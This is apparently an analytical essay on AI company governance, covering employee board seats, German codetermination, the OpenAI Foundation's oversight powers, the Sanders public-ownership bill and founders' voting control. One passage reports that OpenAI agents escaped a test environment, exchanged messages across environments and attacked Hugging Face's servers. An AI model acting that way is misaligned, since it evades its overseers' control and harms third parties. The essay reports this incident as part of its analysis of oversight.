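Two employee directors would have been enough to keep Altman in office, or three if he had left the meeting because of his personal interest. A German casting vote would not have helped his opponents, because the chair supported him.

It is less certain that employee directors would have voted No. The dismissal surprised the staff, but elected directors would have heard the board's complaints about Altman beforehand and could have questioned him. Some might have agreed with the complaints. Employee directors could also have warned the rest of the board how staff would react. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the board was too far from employees' daily experience to judge this, though it presents this as speculation.

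Altman would most likely have stayed anyway, but without a crisis that removed most of his critics from the board. The directors might then have negotiated limits on his power. German procedure would also have encouraged negotiation, because it can require up to a month of mediation before a dismissal. But a month would also have given Altman time to organise his supporters, which is presumably why the directors acted in secret.

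The board already included employees, but the staff had not elected them. Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and signed the employees' letter against the dismissal three days later. The other directors could not tell from his vote what the staff wanted.

### The foundation since October 2025

OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of stock called Class N, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

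The Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by campaigners. When the Foundation considers removing one of these nine from the company's board, that director and the other eight therefore have nine of the 11 votes. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Bosch also puts partners of its controlling trust on the supervisory board, but they fill fewer than a third of its seats.

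The boards changed twice in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY joined both boards in July. Both companies are OpenAI customers. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, is the only other director who sits on that board alone.

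Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the reorganisation, points out that ordinary shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the closing, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors 47%. If every share has one vote, the shareholders other than the Foundation have 74% of the votes, enough to remove a director unless holders of about 7.4% side with the Foundation. Shareholders could remove three of the nine directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose their successors.

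Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, whereas the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Its directors are responsible for this money, though they do not own it. A delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned to give away in a year. The Not For Private Gain coalition fears that the prospect of extra shares could bias the safety committee towards speed.

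The Foundation could reduce this conflict by selling its shares and still keep its Class N stock and its right to appoint the board, as Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. But it would then have no ordinary votes to defend its directors against the other shareholders.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed version of OpenAI's commitments:

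- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over the company's actions in this area. It can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
- At least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board.
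- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.

The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are similar. These promises are stronger than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance its mission against profit, and an official whom investors did not choose can enforce them. But OpenAI has not published what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell how far the committee's approval right extends.

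The committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested a model's delay and had caused other delays by asking for more information, as quoted in the coalition's September update, Not For Private Gain (2026). Weissman had earlier called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony partly addresses that criticism, and there is less public evidence of Anthropic's trust using its power. But Kolter also said that the committee had met no resistance, so these delays do not show who would win a dispute.

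In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team had noticed in May that AI agents were exchanging messages across test environments, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". About 700 agents later took part in the attack.

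The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told it about the warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety", although the Foundation has the power to halt releases.

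In November 2026, California sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face hack entirely foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices the state objects to. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified.

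### Do employees with shares think like investors?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from traditional shareholders, when the greater threat comes from employees and computing suppliers. Shareholders can sue or vote, but employees and suppliers can stop the company from operating. If they also own shares, they want profit as much as any other investor and have far more power to insist on it.

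Owning shares can change an employee's view of risk. Suppose an early release has a 90% chance of raising the share price by half and a 10% chance of destroying the company. An employee with $2 million in shares gains $700,000 on average (0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million). An employee without shares gains nothing if the release succeeds and loses $100,000 in pay while looking for a new job if the company fails, for an average loss of $10,000. Neither calculation includes harm to the public.

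The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But safety is hard to measure. Such awards also typically pay out after three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Longer waiting periods would make recruiting harder.

Some employees have put safety or other principles ahead of their jobs. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. In February 2026 the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over the company's advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads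 alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon but stayed at the company, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Shares can also deter employees from speaking out. Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this rule after it became public. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for anonymous ways to report dangers and protection from retaliation, because ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated. California has since protected some employees who report catastrophic risks.

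The largest collective appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came in July 2026 with 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. ABC7 Los Angeles' headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstates the request, since the signers wanted only the option to slow down.

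An early count in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatures, found 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Almost a quarter of all signers withheld their names, which suggests that many saw some risk in signing. Yet they weren't opposing their employers, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed (Fortune, 2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* is also compatible with an investor's interests. If every company slows down, none falls behind and employees' shares may keep most of their value, but if only one does, its employees bear the cost. Someone could therefore sincerely sign the statement and still vote against delaying their own company's next model. The resignations are better evidence that shares do not determine people's views, since leaving usually means giving up unvested shares. But people who resign can't vote in a staff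 election, and those who remain may be less worried about safety on average.

### Why German employees are different

Employee representatives in Germany mostly speak for people who need their present jobs. The contrast with AI researchers is large:

| | German industrial worker | Researcher at a leading AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Mostly wages, often set by a collective agreement | Salary and shares, which can be worth much more |
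| If a risky plan succeeds | Perhaps a safer job | Possibly a fortune |
| If it fails | May have to retrain or move | Loses share value but can find another job |
| Strongest threat | A strike or costly delay | Joining a competitor |

Employees at Volkswagen and Bosch bargained for guarantees against dismissal, but researchers whom several companies want to hire need such guarantees much less. Their views on growth and risk may be closer to those of shareholders than to those of a German works council.

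This does not apply to everyone at an AI company. Office and support staff may own few shares and be easier to replace, so they are more like German workers. A threat to resign gives the most power to the employees whose departure would hurt the company most, whereas an election gives every employee one vote. An elected employee director might therefore represent the staff better than those employees would.

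### What a seat would add to a threat to resign

The employees' threat to resign worked in 2023 because nearly all of them made it at once, over a question that was easy to understand. Such a threat is far weaker when only a few employees are worried. If 5% of them left over the safety of a model, the company could replace them and would have fewer sceptics than before. An employee director could raise the same concern before the decision, but the rest of a nine-member board could outvote that director 8 to 1.

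A seat would also carry information in both directions, as employee representation apparently did in Finland. During the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, an elected director might have heard about the escaped agents from colleagues and asked managers about them. But the staff who saw the agents' messages in May did not realise how serious they were, so they would have had no reason to warn a director.

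Employees who sign a letter may follow their own interests, but an employee director of OpenAI Group would have a legal duty to consider only the mission on safety matters, even if a delay reduced the value of their own shares. The duty would be hard to enforce, because directors rarely admit that they voted for their own financial gain. Other directors could still cite it to object to an argument about the share price, which they cannot do when employees threaten to leave, because those employees have no such duty.

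German law forbids companies to disadvantage employee representatives because of their board work, and shareholders cannot remove them. Under OpenAI's present rules, the Foundation could remove an employee director at any time, and the director's managers would still decide their pay and promotion. An employee director would also have to keep board secrets, which could prevent the kind of public warning that Coxon gave after leaving.

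Christiano's appointment offers some of these advantages without an election. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano used to work at OpenAI and now sits on the committee that can halt its releases, with a duty to the mission. But the staff did not choose Christiano and cannot keep Christiano on the board.

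The best argument for a seat may be that employees could soon lose the power they get from threatening to quit. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If that happens, a company could keep operating after losing most of its researchers, and another employer would have less reason to hire them all. A letter like the one that brought Altman back would then be a much weaker threat, but a legally protected vote would count as much as before.

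## Proposals for public and employee seats, applied to founder-controlled companies

No American law gives employees a protected vote on their company's board. The most ambitious recent proposal for AI companies would give seats to the government instead. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (June 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed moving half of these companies' stock into a public fund and promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board". The Senate bill introduced on 18 June, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, does not guarantee the government half of the seats or provide a way to break a tie.

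### Half the stock, but how many seats?

The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These companies include chip makers and cloud providers as well as the three developers Sanders named: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

A covered company would pay a one-time tax in new shares. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to the government, as the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, so an investor's 10% stake would fall to 5%. The government would receive half of every class of stock, and whenever the company issued more shares, it would have to issue an equal number to the government.

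A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose the public directors. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, picking four (including the chair) from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. No more than four could belong to one party. One commissioner would represent labour, but neither unions nor the companies' employees would choose that person.

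The commission would have to elect as many directors as the fund's shares allow. That could easily be the whole board, because American shareholders usually fill each seat separately and the candidate with the most votes wins. Holders of 92% of the votes took part in Meta's annual meeting in May (Meta, 2026). If existing shareholders turned out at the same rate after the transfer, they would cast 46% of the available votes and the fund 50%, so the fund could fill every seat. If all the other shareholders voted for the same candidates, the election would be tied, and under Delaware law the sitting directors would stay in office. Equal representation would therefore require an agreement between the two sides.

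If they did agree on equal numbers, a tied board vote would normally defeat the motion. Neither side could force a decision on the other, which is how Germany's Federal Constitutional Court defined true parity in 1979.

Because the fund would get half of every share class, it would apparently get half the votes in the special classes that Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation use to choose directors. Neither body could then elect a director if the fund objected, so the bill would weaken two existing protections for the public while creating a new one.

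### Seats that come with ownership

German employees elect board members because they work for the company, and the shareholders keep all of the capital. The fund's directors would represent an owner, which makes them closer to Lower Saxony's representatives at Volkswagen, although the state's stake is much smaller than the fund's.

Ownership would give the public a financial interest in AI companies' growth. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would provide more than $1,000 per person. A safety measure that reduced the companies' value by a tenth would then cost each person about $100 a year. In *Bernie Sanders' meeting with tech CEO sparks discussion on public ownership*, a socialist critique, Cooper objects that public services would come to depend on the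 companies' success, and calls for full public ownership under workers' control.

The bill tries to limit this conflict. Public directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Nobody could sue them for pursuing these goals at shareholders' expense. But the fund would have to make its payouts without selling shares, so if the companies paid small dividends, politicians would have reason to press for larger ones.

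The American Action Forum, which favours free markets, also objects that one commission would choose directors at competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors' conduct, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the directors have the same goals. The ban might also prevent one of the fund's most useful safety measures, which is to make every leading developer delay its next model so that no company falls behind the others. A court could easily rule that using the commission's votes this way is coordination.

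The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Republicans control Congress, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional. Sam Altman met Sanders in June and rejected 50% public ownership, according to Cooper.

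### Proposals for employee seats

The best-known American plan for employee seats, Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2018 Accountable Capitalism Act, was not about AI. It would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter and let their employees elect at least 40% of directors. Political spending would have needed the approval of three-quarters of the directors, so the directors elected by employees could have blocked it by voting together. Congress never voted on the bill.

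The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, recommends in *Shared Code* that AI companies give employees more say, for example through worker-run committees. It cites German codetermination as a model and wants the committees to include support staff as well as elite engineers. The committees would need careful design, because American labour law forbids employers to set up or control employee bodies that negotiate over pay and working conditions. A company would be less likely to break that rule if its committee advised only on model safety.

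*Shared Code* also describes Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. The project expected employees to gain control of the board over time. But such shares give more power to employees who own more stock. An employee with $5 million of stock has 50 times as many votes as a colleague with $100,000, whereas in a German board election each would have one vote.

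The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that employees may not serve the public interest when a few of them stand to gain a lot of money. It therefore also suggests a council of experts and members of the public, which could have its own board seat, though the other directors could outvote whoever held it.

Neither AI companies' staff nor unions seem to have campaigned for board seats in 2025 or 2026. The large employee appeal of July 2026 did not ask for any. Highly paid researchers who can threaten to leave may see little need for a seat, but that does not explain why unions haven't asked for one on behalf of other staff.

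### Three founders who control the vote

In Germany, employee representatives sometimes win because the shareholder representatives split. A split is less likely when one person chooses all the shareholder representatives, as at Meta and at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, leads the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, where her power as founder reportedly extends to votes on the board itself.

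Mark Zuckerberg controls more than 61% of Meta's votes, according to a shareholder proposal reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The results of the May 2026 meeting support that figure, since the Class B shares represented there accounted for about 61% of all votes in the company. Those shares carry ten votes each, and almost all of them belong to Zuckerberg. Meta's other shareholders therefore cannot outvote him even if they all agree. At the May meeting, shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals, including one for equal voting rights (Barchart, 2026).

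Elon Musk controlled about 79% of SpaceX's votes with 42% of its equity in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). The June listing will have changed these figures somewhat, but SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its registration statement, told investors that Musk would still control the election of the whole board. Two further rules protect that control:

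- Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists, as CII (2026), an association of large investors, pointed out in a letter to the company. Musk holds most of these shares.
- Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director, according to Fortune (2026).

In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, the law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the removal rule "not common" because boards usually keep the power to dismiss the chief executive.

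Murati's reported arrangement is even more unusual. *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* (Palazzolo and Mascarenhas, 2025) reported that the terms of a planned investment gave Murati's board vote the weight of all the other directors' votes plus one. Fortune (2025) reported that the founding team would also have shares with 100 times the normal voting weight. The company is private, so outsiders cannot easily check whether these terms still apply.

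### A German-style board at each company

Meta nominated 12 directors in 2026. Suppose employees elected some of them, Zuckerberg's votes elected the rest, and all the employee directors opposed a motion that Zuckerberg supported. The table shows how many of the other directors would have to join them to block the motion if everyone attended and voted.

| Employee seats out of 12 | If the vote is tied | Shareholder-side directors needed to stop the motion |
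|---|---|---|
| None | Motion fails | 6 |
| 4 (one-third) | Motion fails | 2 |
| 5 (Warren's 40%, rounded up) | Motion fails | 1 |
| 6 | Chair's casting vote | 1 |
| 6 | Motion fails | None |

Six directors would currently have to oppose Zuckerberg to stop the motion, but on a German-style board, one joining the employee directors would be enough. The casting vote would still decide every dispute in which Zuckerberg's directors stayed loyal, but the employee seats would give each independent-minded director much more power.

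Zuckerberg could vote out the dissenting director at the next annual meeting, because Meta's directors all face election every year, as its *Proxy Statement* (2026) confirms. Volkswagen's employees could rely on Lower Saxony in July 2026 partly because the families that hold most of the votes cannot dismiss the state's two board members. At Meta, no other shareholder has board seats of its own.

A German-style board would conflict with SpaceX's own rules. On a 20-seat board, the 51% of seats reserved for Class B directors comes to 11, leaving nine, one fewer than employees would need for parity. A law could override this rule and give employees ten seats, but Musk would still choose the other ten directors, who could elect a loyal chair to break ties. Even if all ten employee directors and several of Musk's own choices wanted a new chief executive, they could not dismiss Musk unless the law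 also removed the Class B shareholders' exclusive right to dismiss him. German law does not allow a company to take the power to dismiss its chief executive away from the supervisory board.

If Murati's vote at Thinking Machines still has its reported weight, one more than all other directors' votes combined, adding board seats would not let the others outvote Murati. Murati would win 5 to 4 against four other directors, and 10 to 9 if employees elected five more. Murati would need no allies, while a German chair on a 20-seat board needs nine to reach the tie that the casting vote breaks. The investor Nnamdi Okike told Fortune that such control "invalidates the core function of the board".

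The Sanders bill would affect the three founders differently. At Meta and SpaceX, the fund would own half of every class of stock, which would end the founder's voting majority. The bill would also require companies to separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days, and the AI company could not share an executive or director with a company outside AI. Zuckerberg would have to choose between Meta's AI business and its social networks, and Musk between xAI and rockets. Most of Meta's outside directors could join the AI company's board only if they gave up their jobs at companies such as Stripe and DoorDash. But the bill does not prohibit giving one director extra votes. If Thinking Machines grew large enough for the bill to apply, the fund could own half of its stock and still lose every board vote to Murati, unless it found a way to replace her.

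### What seats could do when the founder cannot lose

Employee directors who lose every vote can still obtain information. American directors generally have the right to inspect their company's records, which matters most at private companies that publish no accounts, such as Thinking Machines. Employee directors can also have their warnings recorded in the minutes. If a model later causes harm, a founder who heard such a warning can hardly claim nobody foresaw the danger, and courts or regulators may demand the minutes as evidence.

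Access to committees would matter too. Meta's audit and privacy committee oversees compliance in generative AI, but stock exchange rules require its members to be independent, which excludes employees, including those who know most about Meta's models. Employees could get around this by electing an outsider, such as a union official or a safety researcher, as German employees partly do through the union seats.

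An employee seat can also help a founder anticipate how staff will react. In January 2026 Murati told a staff meeting that Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the technology chief, had been fired. The Decoder reported that two other researchers resigned by Slack message before the meeting ended, and that Murati was caught off guard. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that all three were returning to OpenAI. An employee director might have warned Murati that others would follow Zoph. Murati could have ignored the warning, but a founder's control of board votes does not prevent researchers from leaving.

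To stop a founder, a veto over specific decisions would work better than a minority of seats. *Shared Code* describes a "golden share" that an outside organisation could use to block certain violations of a company's mission. The holder would not need a majority, so it could stop even Zuckerberg, as long as his votes could not abolish the share.

### Would codetermination suit American companies?

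The law professors Jens Dammann and Horst Eidenmüller responded to Warren's bill and similar plans in *Codetermination: A Poor Fit for U.S. Corporations* (2020). They argued that even if codetermination works in Germany, it would burden American companies more than German ones and benefit them less, because the United States has different laws and institutions.

Several differences between the United States and Germany support their view. American companies have one board, so employee directors would sit with the executives they supervise and take part in more business decisions than German employee representatives do. German unions often negotiate pay for a whole industry, which keeps many wage disputes out of the boardroom, while American unions mostly negotiate with single companies. Share ownership is also less concentrated in the United States, so the shareholder side would be more likely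 to split and let the employee side decide.

Supporters of employee seats reply that none of these differences makes codetermination impossible. A law could, for instance, exclude employee directors from decisions about pay negotiations. In *Codetermination in Theory and Practice* (2021), the law professors Grant Hayden and Matthew Bodie argue that American objections rely too much on theory and give too little weight to Europe's experience. Norwegian companies have employee directors on a single board, and the carmaker Chrysler put the head of its main union on its board in 1980. But both examples involve a minority of seats, so they are weak evidence about parity.

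The objection about scattered shareholders hardly applies to Meta or SpaceX, because one person can choose every shareholder representative there. That makes the shareholder side more united than at most German companies. The objection about the single board is much stronger, because a founder could be chief executive, controlling shareholder and chair at once, and use the casting vote to approve management's own proposals. German law prevents this by barring executives from the supervisory board. An American law could give the casting vote to a chair from outside management, although the founder's votes would still elect that person.

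Founders could also avoid the law by reincorporating in another state. In the United States, the state where a company is incorporated sets most of the rules for its board, and a founder with a majority of the votes can reincorporate without persuading other shareholders. SpaceX has already moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. If Delaware alone required employee seats, the companies with the most powerful founders could leave most easily. Warren's plan would have prevented this by requiring a federal charter wherever a company was incorporated.
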